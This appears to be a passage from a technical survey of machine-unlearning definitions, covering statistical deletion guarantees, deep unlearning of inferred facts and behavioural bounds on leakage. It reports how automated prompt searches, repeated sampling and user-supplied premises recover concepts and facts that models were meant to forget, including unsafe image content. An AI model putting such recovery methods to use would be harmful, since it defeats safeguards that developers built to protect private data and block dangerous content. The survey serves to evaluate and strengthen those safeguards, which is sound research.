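For Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance, in any number of dimensions, let Δ be the distance between the means of p₁ and p₂ in standard deviations. The permitted means are those within ε of the mean of p₂ and at least α from the mean of p₁. In the worked example, Δ = 3. With ε = 0.5, every mean from 2.5 to 3.5 is permitted if α is at most 2.5. If α is 3.2, only means from 3.2 to 3.5 are permitted, and if α is 3.6, none are.

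The largest possible α is Δ + ε. This is the same frontier Allouah and colleagues found for KL divergence, in different units, so for bell curves the new definition mostly makes the numbers easier to interpret.

With several unwanted domains, each excludes its own ball, and in high dimensions it is computationally hard to determine whether any permitted mean is left. (The paper's formula for one dimension overlooks gaps between the excluded intervals. For unwanted means of 0 and 6, a retained mean of 3, α = 2 and ε = 0.5, it gives no permitted mean, although every mean from 2.5 to 3.5 works.)

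The same geometry holds for some other families:

- In one dimension, the bell curve can be replaced by any symmetric noise with a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm curves downwards. The Laplace distribution is an example. The baselines then use the same noise.
- In the Gaussian white noise model, each observation is a whole curve, made up of a signal plus white noise. The distance between two distributions is the square root of the integrated squared difference between their signals.

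These results require p, p₁ and p₂ to differ only in location. In infinite dimensions, even two Gaussian distributions with the same mean are often perfectly distinguishable if their covariances differ.

Poisson distributions behave differently. Suppose a word appears on average four times per document in the unwanted domain and once in the retained one. If the removal baseline is a Poisson pair with means 1 and 3, and the preservation baseline is a pair with means 1 and 0.8, the edited data can have any mean from 1 to 1.2. A mean below 1 would be further from the unwanted domain, but this preservation baseline rules it out because its second mean is smaller than its first.

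Some pairs of Poisson distributions cannot be ranked by how easy they are to tell apart. One pair is at least as easy to tell apart as another at every error rate only if its means have at least as large a difference and at least as large a ratio, and the means increase in both pairs or decrease in both. Means of 10 and 13 have a larger difference than means of 1 and 3 but a smaller ratio, so each pair is easier to tell apart at some error rates. Data can therefore satisfy a baseline at one value of t and fail it at another.

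### What the deletion rules achieve

Deleting unwanted samples reaches only part of the possible region. If sampling error is ignored and random deletion leaves n₁′ unwanted samples alongside n₂ retained ones, the fitted curve achieves

α = n₂Δ/(n₁′ + n₂) and ε = n₁′Δ/(n₁′ + n₂).

With random deletion, α and ε always add up to Δ, whereas the frontier allows α to exceed Δ by ε. In the worked example, random deletion gives α = 2.5 at ε = 0.5, when 3.5 is possible.

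Pandey and Kulkarni call this an information-computation gap. The term usually refers to problems that no known fast algorithm can solve, even though the data contain enough information. This gap instead exists because both rules delete only unwanted samples and have to estimate the means from limited data. Computation is not the obstacle, since an operator can reach the frontier by deleting all the unwanted samples plus the 30% of retained samples nearest to p₁, which moves the fitted mean to about 3.5.

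Pandey and Kulkarni prove that random deletion almost never does better than the values above, apart from sampling error. For selective deletion, they prove only what it is guaranteed to achieve. With a 5% chance of failure, the guarantees in the worked example are about α = 2.4 and ε = 0.6 for both rules, but selective deletion actually achieves 2.73 and 0.27. Part of this gap comes from treating every remaining unwanted sample as if it were as far from p₂ as the farthest one, which is about 2.16 away, when the average distance is 1.60.

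The guarantee for selective deletion is better than the one for random deletion only if the operator deletes more than about half of the unwanted samples and the domains are far enough apart. This seems to be a limitation of the proof, because with unlimited samples in one dimension, the unwanted samples nearest to p₂ always distort the fitted mean less than a random selection of the same size.

Sampling error grows with dimension, roughly as the square root of the ratio of dimensions to samples. With 1,000 retained samples of 1,000 features each, the error allowance alone is about one standard deviation, so the theorem cannot guarantee ε = 0.5.

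### Fitted curves and actual data

All these guarantees describe the fitted bell curve, but as with KL divergence, the actual mixture of samples can give very different results. The table shows type II errors at a type I error of 5%, ignoring random variation in the samples.

| Unwanted samples deleted | Fitted curve against p₁ | Fitted curve against p₂ | Actual data against p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
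| None | 56% | 56% | 90% |
| 800 at random | 20% | 87% | 70% |
| 800 farthest from p₂ | 14% | 92% | 16% |
| All 1,000 | 9% | 95% | 9% |

After random deletion, a sixth of the edited data still comes from p₁. Any test that flags 30% of draws from p₁ therefore flags at least 5% of the edited data, so a test with a type I error of 5% can flag at most 30% of draws from p₁. Selective deletion avoids this limit, as it did with KL divergence.

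Bell-curve baselines are especially unsuitable for such mixtures. If a random share w of the data is unwanted, a test with type I error t can catch at most t/w of the draws from p₁. The catch rate required by a bell-curve baseline shrinks more slowly than t, so it exceeds this limit when t is small enough. With w = 1/6 and α = 1, for example, a test with a type I error of 1% would have to catch 9.2% of the draws, but the limit is 6%. The removal condition therefore fails for every positive α as long as any random share of the unwanted data remains. The preservation condition fails for every ε if the edited data contain even a few examples that p₂ could never produce.

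### Choosing the baselines

The definition allows other baselines, and an operator with real data would do better to start from error rates. Suppose the requirement is a type II error of at most 20% at a type I error of 5%. The matching reference pair is two coins that land heads 5% and 80% of the time. Their trade-off function is two straight line segments, from (0, 1) to (0.05, 0.2) and then to (1, 0). Because trade-off functions are convex, any data that meet the requirement at 5% stay at or below these segments everywhere. In the worked example, the actual data pass after selective deletion and fail after random deletion.

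For preservation, the operator could cap the total variation distance from p₂ at 0.2, which corresponds to the baseline max(0, 0.8 − t). The actual data stay within this cap after either kind of deletion, with distances of about 0.12 for selective deletion and 0.14 for random deletion.

The theory sets no threshold for acceptable error rates. Complete deletion, which gives a type II error of 9% here, is a useful reference point. To get below 9%, the operator would have to distort the retained data, while the unedited data would already meet a requirement of 90%.

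### Distinguishable data and what a model learns

The total variation bounds give a stronger guarantee for preservation than for removal. If the distance between p and p₂ is at most 0.2, any fixed model's error rate on the edited data is within 20 percentage points of its error rate on the retained distribution. A large distance between p and p₁ means only that some function has very different averages on the two distributions. That function need not be the trained model's loss, and may only detect which distribution an example came from.

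Suppose every post on a hate forum ends with the same footer, and an operator strips the footers but keeps the posts. A test for the footer separates the edited data from the unwanted distribution perfectly, so the removal condition holds for every baseline. The model can still learn every hateful sentence. Only the preservation condition limits how many of these posts remain, and a cap of 0.2 on total variation would allow them to make up a fifth of the training data.

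Pandey and Kulkarni state in an appendix that they claim no formal deletion guarantees for models. Elsewhere they say the total variation bounds show that unlearning "guarantees increased loss under the unwanted domain", but the bounds do not imply this. The log-loss theorem of Allouah and colleagues also applies to Pandey and Kulkarni's definition, but it includes a subtraction that makes it empty when two domains differ in their inputs and not in their answers.

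The paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests on text or images. Word counts are the closest match to the distribution families it proves results for, but independent Poisson counts do not capture how real documents repeat words in bursts and use related words together. The true distribution of a text corpus is also unknown, so an operator would have to estimate the trade-off functions from samples. Google Research describes calculating related divergences on high-dimensional real data as notoriously difficult. It makes the calculation manageable with kernel methods, which compare samples by measuring the similarity between pairs of examples.

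Removal is easier to check than preservation. If one classifier separates the edited data from held-out unwanted examples with errors of 5% and 20%, the edited data meets the coin baseline, apart from sampling error. But failing to find a classifier that separates the edited data from the retained distribution doesn't establish preservation, because a better classifier might separate them.

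## Forgetting a fact and whatever implies it

Sometimes the goal is to remove a single fact, such as that two people are siblings. Even a model retrained without any text that states this fact could infer it from information about both people's parents, so a definition that rules out this inference demands more than retraining without those texts.

### Deductive closure

A knowledge base K is a finite set of facts, usually written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Ana, parent of, Ben). A set R of inference rules determines which facts follow from which others. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and every fact that follows from K under R. One can compute it by applying every rule to K, adding the results, and repeating until no new facts appear.

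Deep unlearning, a definition from 2024, treats a fact k as forgotten if the model has lost a set of facts U such that

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

Once U is deleted, the rules can no longer produce k from what is left. U is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. Superficial unlearning, by contrast, removes only k.

### One family and four minimal deletions

Suppose K contains six facts:

- Ben and Clara are siblings (the target).
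- Ana is a parent of Ben.
- Ana is a parent of Clara.
- Paul is a parent of Ben.
- Paul is a parent of Clara.
- Ana and Paul are married.

There are two rules. People who share a parent are siblings, and the spouse of a parent is also a parent. (Real families break the second rule, but it will do here.)

Deleting only the target isn't enough, because the first rule restores it. Deleting Ana's link to Ben as well doesn't help, since Paul is still Ben's parent. There are exactly four minimal deletions, and all include the target.

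| Deleted besides the target | What the model still knows |
|---|---|
| Both of Ben's parents | Clara is the child of Ana and Paul, a married couple |
| Both of Clara's parents | Ben is the child of Ana and Paul, a married couple |
| Ana–Ben, Paul–Clara and the marriage | Ana is Clara's parent, and Paul is Ben's |
| Ana–Clara, Paul–Ben and the marriage | Ana is Ben's parent, and Paul is Clara's |

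The definition accepts all four deletions. The first two remove three facts each and the last two remove four, so a minimal deletion need not be the smallest. Preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between the first two. If Ben made the request, Clara might reasonably object to the second, but the definition doesn't rank the first above it.

### Two precedents in logic

Logicians studied this problem long before language models existed. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson studied how to contract a theory so that it no longer implies a proposition p. Their model is still the core of belief revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. It starts from the maximal subsets of the theory that do not imply p. In the family example, these are the sets of facts that remain after each of the four minimal deletions.

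A selection function then picks one or more of these subsets, and the contracted theory keeps only what the selected subsets have in common. The choice that deep unlearning leaves open thus becomes an explicit input. Someone who wants to treat Ben and Clara equally can select the first two rows of the table, but the theory then loses the parents of both and keeps only the marriage. Alchourrón and colleagues prove that these operations satisfy a list of postulates for rational contraction, and that no other operations do.

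One of those postulates, recovery, is awkward for unlearning because it requires that adding p back to the contracted theory restores everything the contraction removed. A logically closed theory that contains "Ana is a parent of Ben" also contains the weaker statement "if Ben and Clara are siblings, then Ana is a parent of Ben". Contraction can remove the first statement but keeps the second. That makes sense for someone who gives up p and later accepts it again. But if an operator were deleting private data, anyone who added the fact that Ben and Clara are siblings would be able to infer that Ana is Ben's parent. Deep unlearning avoids this because it deletes from a finite list of facts that doesn't include such conditionals.

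The other precedent removes a symbol instead of a belief. To forget p in a formula φ, George Boole's method of 1854 substitutes "true" for p in one copy and "false" in another, then joins the copies with "or":

φ[p/true] ∨ φ[p/false].

Forgetting p in "r implies p, and p implies q" leaves "r implies q". Lin and Reiter extended the idea to first-order logic in 1994, where one can forget a single fact (that John is a student) or a whole relation (being a student). Delgrande (2017) describes the main assumption behind such operations, which is that the result is weaker than the original but still entails every sentence irrelevant to the forgotten item.

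In the family example, this requirement protects the wrong facts. Forgetting the symbol for "Ben and Clara are siblings" leaves all four parent facts in place, because none of them contains it. It removes the inference from those facts to the sibling relationship. A database operator can edit rules this way, but a language model is unlikely to forget, for just one pair of people, that children of the same parents are siblings. Deep unlearning therefore keeps the rules fixed and deletes premises.

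### Unlearning one fact at a time

The first tests of deep unlearning used a synthetic family tree of four generations, with invented birthplaces, birth years and jobs. The researchers fine-tuned four language models until they had memorised it. They then picked 55 family facts, five for each of 11 relations, and unlearned each one separately with four methods. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, these were:

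- Task vector, which trains the model further on the target and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights.
- Who's Harry Potter, which also trains further on the target, but then makes less likely any token whose probability rose as a result.

Recall here is the share of a minimal deletion that the model has forgotten, using whichever minimal deletion gives the highest share. Accuracy measures how many of the other facts the model retains. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns, and the table gives the average accuracy at settings where recall was at least 0.8.

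| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method kept 80% of the other facts, even though each run had only one target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy, so the damage came from trying to remove the supporting facts too. Some targets require deleting more than ten facts. The losses also fell mainly on related knowledge. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

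A model with a recall of 0.8 may also still be able to deduce the target. Because the deletion is minimal, restoring any one of its facts makes the target deducible again. Even a model that has lost nine out of ten of these facts can therefore deduce the target, unless it has also lost some other fact that the deduction needs. The table probably understates how hard the task is.

The rules also miss some clues in the data. Children in the synthetic tree usually have their father's surname and are usually born in the same state as a parent, so a model that had forgotten every family relationship could still make a good guess that two people who share a rare surname are related. Deductive closure leaves out such guesses. It also assumes that the model draws every certain conclusion, but a model may know both premises and fail to combine them.

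### Cutting the cheapest facts

Later work relaxes the assumption that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, evaluate unlearning with confidence scores on correlated facts, and Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, build a definition on such scores. Let u(t) be the model's confidence in a fact t after unlearning, adjusted to match how often the model is right. A supporting path P is a chain of facts that together imply the target e, and its confidence is that of its weakest fact. For a threshold γ, the model has deeply unlearned e if

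u(e) ≤ γ and min_{t∈P} u(t) ≤ γ

for every supporting path P that the original model had. With γ = 0.3, a path whose facts have confidences of 0.9 and 0.25 counts as broken.

This definition applies its test to each path separately, which is risky when there are many paths. Suppose ten independent paths each have a 25% chance of being intact. All ten pass the test at γ = 0.3, yet the chance that at least one is intact is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

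Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose which facts to delete. They treat the supporting facts as a network between the target's subject and its object, and weight each fact by the model's confidence in it. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path between the two. If Ana were the only known parent, and the model assigned 95% confidence to her being Ben's parent but only 60% to her being Clara's, the cut would remove the link to Clara. Confidence is a crude measure of how much is lost by deleting a fact, though, because a model can have low confidence in a fact on which many other conclusions depend.

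The first step is to find the paths. The method, called DUMIC, asks the model for facts about the target's subject and follows the connections outwards. It also searches the model's intermediate layers for names that do not appear in its answers, and another language model checks whether each path implies the target. Reading the intermediate layers raised the share of targets with at least one verified path from 76% to 93% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 91% to 96% for Qwen3.5 27B.

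For each of these two models, the researchers chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, favouring those with the most supporting paths, and unlearned them with five methods. The table shows results averaged over the five methods. "Paths" is the average loss of confidence along supporting paths, where 0 means no change and 1 means every path is broken. "Nearby" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

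| Forget set | Qwen, paths | Qwen, nearby | Gemma, paths | Gemma, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The minimum cut looks like a good compromise, especially for Gemma, where it weakened the paths considerably and did almost no damage to nearby facts. Oddly, the first row shows that unlearning the targets alone had already broken most of Qwen's supporting paths, although the supporting facts were not in the forget set. This is probably because all these facts concern the same few characters, so damage to one spreads to the others. When the researchers instead trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), unlearning Qwen's targets alone gave scores from −0.64 to 0.11. The supporting facts mostly survived,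 and in three of the five cases the model's confidence in them rose. With the minimum cut, the scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.79.

The path score also depends only on the supporting facts, so it does not test whether the model can still reach the target by reasoning. Qwen's average for the minimum cut also worsened, from 0.92 with 100 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search misses more paths for the additional targets.

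### Questions that take several steps

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests forgetting with questions that use the target fact as one step towards a different answer. For example, a model that has forgotten that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should also fail to say which physicist who developed relativity won one. Dahal and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to forget facts using only direct questions and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete forgetting. NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions but 0.41 on questions with two or three steps. Their own method, which suppresses the target while training the model to keep neighbouring facts, scored 1.00 on both but only 0.73 on questions that ask for the relation in reverse.

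A perfect score on such questions shows that the model no longer uses the target as a premise. It does not show deep unlearning, because the model may still retain other facts that imply the target. A method that protects the target's neighbours may protect those facts too.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, vary the form of the reasoning. They write questions that require six kinds of inference:

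- following a chain of relations
- applying a general rule to a particular case
- moving a property from one name to another name for the same thing
- finding what satisfies several conditions at once
- eliminating alternatives
- reasoning backwards from a false consequence

They then measure how much of its original accuracy a model loses on each kind. The results differ wildly. A method called PALU removed 80% of Qwen3 14B's accuracy on direct questions and none of its accuracy on backward reasoning. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse, removing 72% on direct questions, 89% on backward reasoning and just 33% on elimination. (Elimination questions involve several candidate answers, so some of the remaining accuracy may be lucky guesses.)

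Whether deep unlearning succeeds therefore depends on the choice of R. A deletion that is safe under family rules may not be safe once R includes reasoning by elimination or about alternative names, and nobody has a complete list of the inferences a language model can make.

### A concept as every fact about one entity

Deleting one fact at a time is a poor fit for a request to forget a person. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define a concept as the set of all triples in which a given entity is the subject or the object. Let U be that set, and let g be a function that extracts the triples stated in a text. For every prompt x and every triple in U, they require that

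if the triple is not in g(x), then it is not in g(x followed by the model's answer).

For example, suppose the entity is Harry Potter. If the prompt is "Who defeated Voldemort?" and the model answers "Harry Potter", the prompt and answer together contain a triple that the prompt alone did not, so the model fails. Nobody can check every prompt, a problem that the definitions in the next section address directly. Yamashita and colleagues test two narrower requirements. Node unlearning requires the model not to name the entity when given facts about it, and edge unlearning requires it not to supply the facts when given the name.

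Their method prompts the model itself for triples and descriptive sentences about the entity, then unlearns those. In tests on 30 real people from Wikipedia, both this method and plain gradient ascent reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on node and edge questions about the target to zero. Of the questions about other people that the original model had answered correctly, the model still answered 70% of node questions and 84% of edge questions correctly after the new method, compared with 9% and 12% after gradient ascent.

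The triples the model produced covered only 38% of the facts it had learned about the target, yet edge accuracy still fell to zero. So the method also suppressed many facts that were not in those triples. This may be real generalisation, or the model may have learned to give no useful answer when the name appears, and the accuracy scores cannot distinguish the two.

Deleting every triple about Ben removes the sibling fact and both of his parent facts, which make up the first row of the family table. If each rule's conclusion mentions only people who appear in its premises, as both family rules do, then facts that leave Ben out can't imply a fact about him. Deleting the concept of Ben therefore achieves deep unlearning of every fact about him. The guarantee fails if the model also stores facts about him under another name, which is why Wang and colleagues had to merge "Lily Evans" with "Lily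 Potter". The definition also doesn't apply to knowledge that triples express badly, such as how to make a bomb, which Yamashita and colleagues leave for future work.

The formal condition is stricter than deductive closure in one respect. If a prompt states that Ana has two children, Ben and Clara, and asks how Ben and Clara are related, a model that answers "siblings" has output a triple the prompt did not contain. It fails the condition even if it retained no information about Ben and inferred the answer from the prompt alone.

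### Rebuilding a concept or supplying it in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that no deletion, even exact unlearning, can keep a capable model from reasoning its way back to what was removed. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger perfectly, but every property that defines a tiger is also part of a cat or a zebra. Removing "striped" would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. If those properties remain, someone can describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

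The argument combines two separate routes to recovering the target. In the first, the model rebuilds the target from what it has kept, without help from the user. A closure-based definition addresses this route directly, since it requires that k not be in Ω(K∖U, R). Meeting this requirement means losing permitted facts too, and the loss may be large when the target and useful knowledge share premises, as tigers and zebras do.

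In the second route, the user supplies what is missing. If the prompt contains a set of facts P, the relevant closure is

Ω((K∖U) ∪ P, R).

No choice of U can keep k out of this set for every P, because P can contain k itself. That case is trivial, since the user already knows the answer. A prompt that supplies a harmless premise is more worrying. After the first deletion in the family example, the model still retains the fact that Ana is Clara's parent, so a user who mentions that Ana is Ben's parent can get it to infer that Ben and Clara are siblings.

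Minimal deletions are especially weak here, because a user never needs to supply more than one of the deleted facts. Deleting all four parent facts would force the user to supply at least two, but the model would also lose more of its permitted knowledge. The goal of preserving as much knowledge as possible therefore conflicts with the goal of resisting prompts, and the definition of deep unlearning includes only the goal of preserving knowledge.

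The tiger example belongs mainly to the second route. A model that has lost the definition of a tiger still has the concepts of stripes and cats, but someone has to supply the information that the combination matters. Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments, but the models trained without dangerous biology, described earlier, did answer questions when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, because unlearning cannot control what information users supply.

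A model that answers correctly when the prompt supplies the missing premises may still have forgotten the fact, though such an answer matters for preventing misuse. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, which can hide how well unlearning worked. To test whether the model can infer the fact from what it still knows, an evaluator has to leave the missing premises out of the prompt.

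## Bounding the chance that the model produces the concept

Someone who runs an image generator may care only that no prompt can make it draw a certain actor, whether the face is stored in the model or assembled from hints in the prompt. Behavioural forgetting formally defines this goal using only the model's outputs.

### A limit for every prompt

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, state the definition for image generators. A concept oracle O is an idealised judge, with O(x, c) = 1 if the image x contains the concept c and 0 otherwise. An unlearned model achieves ε-robust unlearning of c if, for every prompt p,

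Pr[O(x, c) = 1] ≤ ε,

where x is an image that the model generates at random from p. This ε is the highest permitted chance of an unwanted image. With ε = 0.01, neither "a horse in a field" nor "a jockey at the racetrack" may produce a horse more than 1% of the time.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, give a version for language models. Let Y(k) be the set of responses that reveal a piece of knowledge k. For every query x and every k on the removal list, they require

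Pr[y ∈ Y(k) | x] ≤ ε,

while the model's other capabilities stay about the same. Taken literally, this forbids the model to repeat a secret that the user has just typed. In their experiments, a response therefore counts as a leak only if it contains information that one could not infer from the question.

Neither formula includes training data, so nobody has to find the full concept set or train a reference model. But a program that returns a blank image for every prompt also satisfies the limit, so preservation has to be a separate condition.

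A filter can also meet the limit without changing the weights. In Kim and colleagues' method, the original model drafts an answer, a search finds the items on the removal list that most resemble it, and a small add-on network rewrites the draft if it reveals any of them. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, with GPT-4o as the oracle. On indirect questions, such as one about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", the method cut leakage by 69.2%. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states on the forget set, cut it by 6.7%, and ECO, which screens the questions, cut it by 11.2%. The original model is unchanged, so clean outputs do not rule out information in its hidden states or recovery by further training.

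Outputs that each pass on their own can still reveal an answer together. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, Kim and colleagues' system chose the right option 0.08% of the time, down from 62.45%, but still picked one of the options 97% of the time. Guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. A user who repeated the same question enough times could probably identify the right option as the one the system almost never picks.

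Still, some researchers think unlearning should target a model's outputs. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) defines the goal as a system that reveals nothing about the deleted records, and *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the position in its title.

In practice, researchers must use a classifier in place of the oracle, and its errors limit how small an ε they can measure. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to assign each image one of 65 labels. On test images it recognised 90% of dogs, so it would miss a tenth of any dogs the model still generated after unlearning. It also labelled 1.25% of images of other targets as horses, so a model that never generates horses might appear to generate one occasionally.

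### Asking the same question many times

The limit applies to a single output, but users can repeat a prompt. If the model produces the concept in 1% of its responses to a prompt, the chance that it does so at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measure this directly in *Leak@k*. They draw k answers to each question, score each answer for leakage, and average each question's highest score. When the score is yes or no, the result is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks. The table shows this chance as a percentage for a small Llama model on TOFU.

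| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

The last method, from Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

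The second row shows that retraining does not guarantee a small ε. The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten authors, so its correct answers are presumably lucky guesses, but the oracle still counts them. The model in the last row has overshot by the retraining standard, but is the best of the five by the behavioural standard.

These averages also hide large differences between questions. If every question had a 16.9% chance of leaking from the retrained model, at least one of two answers would leak 31% of the time, and at least one of 128 would leak almost always. The measured figures are 23.6% and 62.2%, so some questions must leak far more often than others. The definition limits the chance of a leak on the worst question.

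For one prompt, sampling can give a statistical guarantee. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) assumes a perfect oracle for detecting leaks and applies a standard confidence bound for proportions. If none of n random answers leaks, then with confidence 1 − α the chance that the next one leaks is at most 1 − α^(1/n). With 1,000 clean answers, this bound is 0.46% at 99% confidence. To keep the chance of any leak in 128 attempts below 1%, the chance per answer has to be below about 0.00008, and confirming that at 99% confidence takes about 59,000 clean answers to the same prompt.

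*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses a proof instead of sampling to bound the probability that the model produces one exact text after one prompt, but the bound doesn't cover paraphrases. If at least 40 tokens of a 50-token text each have a probability of at most 0.5, the whole text has a probability of at most 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

### A certificate for a neighbourhood of prompts

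Nobody can test every prompt, so researchers usually search for prompts that bring the concept back and report how often they succeed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show how much this success rate depends on the number of queries. They ran automated prompt searches against three versions of the image generator SD-Turbo that had unlearned sexual content. With 100 queries, the attacks never succeeded. With 10,000, the average success rate was 8% against the unlearning method ESD, 60% against TraSCE and 65% against UCE. The rates were still rising at that point, and individual runs against TraSCE and UCE reached 80%.

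Their alternative is a statistical upper bound on leakage. An image generator first converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the image. Let x_c be the embedding of a prompt that contains the concept, and let the columns of a matrix U_c be directions in which the concept becomes stronger or weaker. The neighbourhood of the concept is

S_r = {x_c + U_c a : ‖a‖ ≤ r},

which contains every embedding within a distance r of x_c along those directions. The quantity to bound is p*, the probability that the generator produces the concept from an embedding drawn at random from a chosen distribution on S_r.

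To estimate it, Mansi and colleagues move embeddings of concept prompts along a direction that separates them from ordinary prompts. One classifier checks whether each shifted embedding still expresses the concept. If it does, the generator makes an image from it, and a second classifier checks the image. Let q₁ be the share of shifted embeddings that fail the first check, and q₂ the share of generated images in which the second classifier finds the concept. Treating every failed embedding as if it had produced the concept gives the bound

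p* ≤ q₁ + q₂ + e₁ + e₂ + m.

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two classifiers' error rates on labelled data, and m covers sampling error in all four estimates. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, under which N independent trials give a margin of s with confidence 1 − δ if N is at least ln(1/δ)/(2s²). For s = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, this takes about 138,000 trials.

Mansi and colleagues work through the case of violent images from SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning. With 99% confidence,

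p* ≤ 0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.040 = 0.737.

Only the second term, 0.158, comes from images that the classifier judged violent. If the other terms stayed the same, a generator that never produced violent images would still get a bound of 0.579. A high bound may therefore result from poor measurement rather than from the model producing the concept.

They then applied six unlearning methods to two generators and three kinds of concept (artistic styles, celebrities and unsafe content). In 32 of the 36 combinations, the bound was higher than the success rate of every attack. The paper reports an average excess of 16.2%. The average excess over the strongest attack in each combination is about 11 percentage points. The table shows four of the combinations. SSD stands for Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method described earlier.

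| Method and concept | Generator | Strongest attack | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, celebrities | SD-Turbo | 13.3% | 65.2% |
| ESD, celebrities | SDXL-Turbo | 10.8% | 54.2% |
| UCE, unsafe content | SD-Turbo | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| MACE, artistic styles | SD-Turbo | 50.2% | 42.7% |

Mansi and colleagues attribute the large gaps in the first two rows to leakage that the attacks missed. Leakage may explain some of the gaps, but failed embeddings and classifier errors could also produce them.

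The lowest bounds seem too low. On average, the SD-Turbo classifiers misclassified 5.8% of embeddings and 6.9% of images. These error rates and the sampling margins add up to about 0.17, even if no images leak. Six of the 36 bounds are below that level, and the lowest is 0.051. Either the classifiers were unusually accurate for those concepts, or the reported bounds leave out some of the error terms.

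### What an average over the neighbourhood leaves out

In the last row of the table, an attack succeeded more often than the certified upper bound. This can happen because the bound limits an average over a chosen set of embeddings, while an attacker can search anywhere for the worst prompt.

Mansi and colleagues' definition of p* does not support their description of the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood. If p* is 0.05, every embedding might produce the concept 5% of the time, or one embedding in 20 might produce it every time. In the second case, an attacker who could submit embeddings directly would need only about 20 random draws to find one that always produces the concept. Behavioural forgetting with ε = 0.05 permits the first case but rules out the second.

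The neighbourhood in the experiments is also narrow, consisting of movements along a single direction that start from 600 validation prompts and stay close to the point where the first classifier changes its answer. The successful attack prompts were mostly strings of word fragments in several languages. Mansi and colleagues call them unrealistic, which is reasonable if the worry is that ordinary users will come across the concept by accident, but not if the worry is that someone will run attack software on purpose.

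The bound doesn't extend to new prompts with the stated precision either. Each of the 600 prompts supplies about 230 of the 138,000 trials. Those trials are independent once the prompts are fixed, so the margin of half a percentage point is valid for an average over these 600 prompts. For conclusions about other prompts of the same kind, there are only 600 independent observations, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.6 percentage points.

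A certificate for the full definition would have to cover every prompt, and random sampling cannot do that without an assumption about how the model behaves on prompts that were not sampled.

### The entanglement theorem

Wang and colleagues make such an assumption and derive a limit on unlearning from it. They argue that if two concepts share part of the model's internal representation, no method can reliably remove one without disturbing the other.

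Let Φ(p) be the activation that a prompt p produces at a chosen layer and image-generation step, averaged over positions in the image. The activation region R_c of a concept c is the set of Φ(p) for all prompts p whose image contains c. Expanding a region by a radius ρ adds every point within ρ of it. The entanglement coefficient κ of a target concept is the fraction of its expanded region's volume that lies inside the expanded region of some other concept.

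Preservation here means that activations for other concepts stay where they were. With Φ̂ for the activations after unlearning, the model achieves γ-preservation if the average of ‖Φ̂(p) − Φ(p)‖ over prompts for other concepts is less than γ. The theorem states that ε-robust unlearning then requires

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

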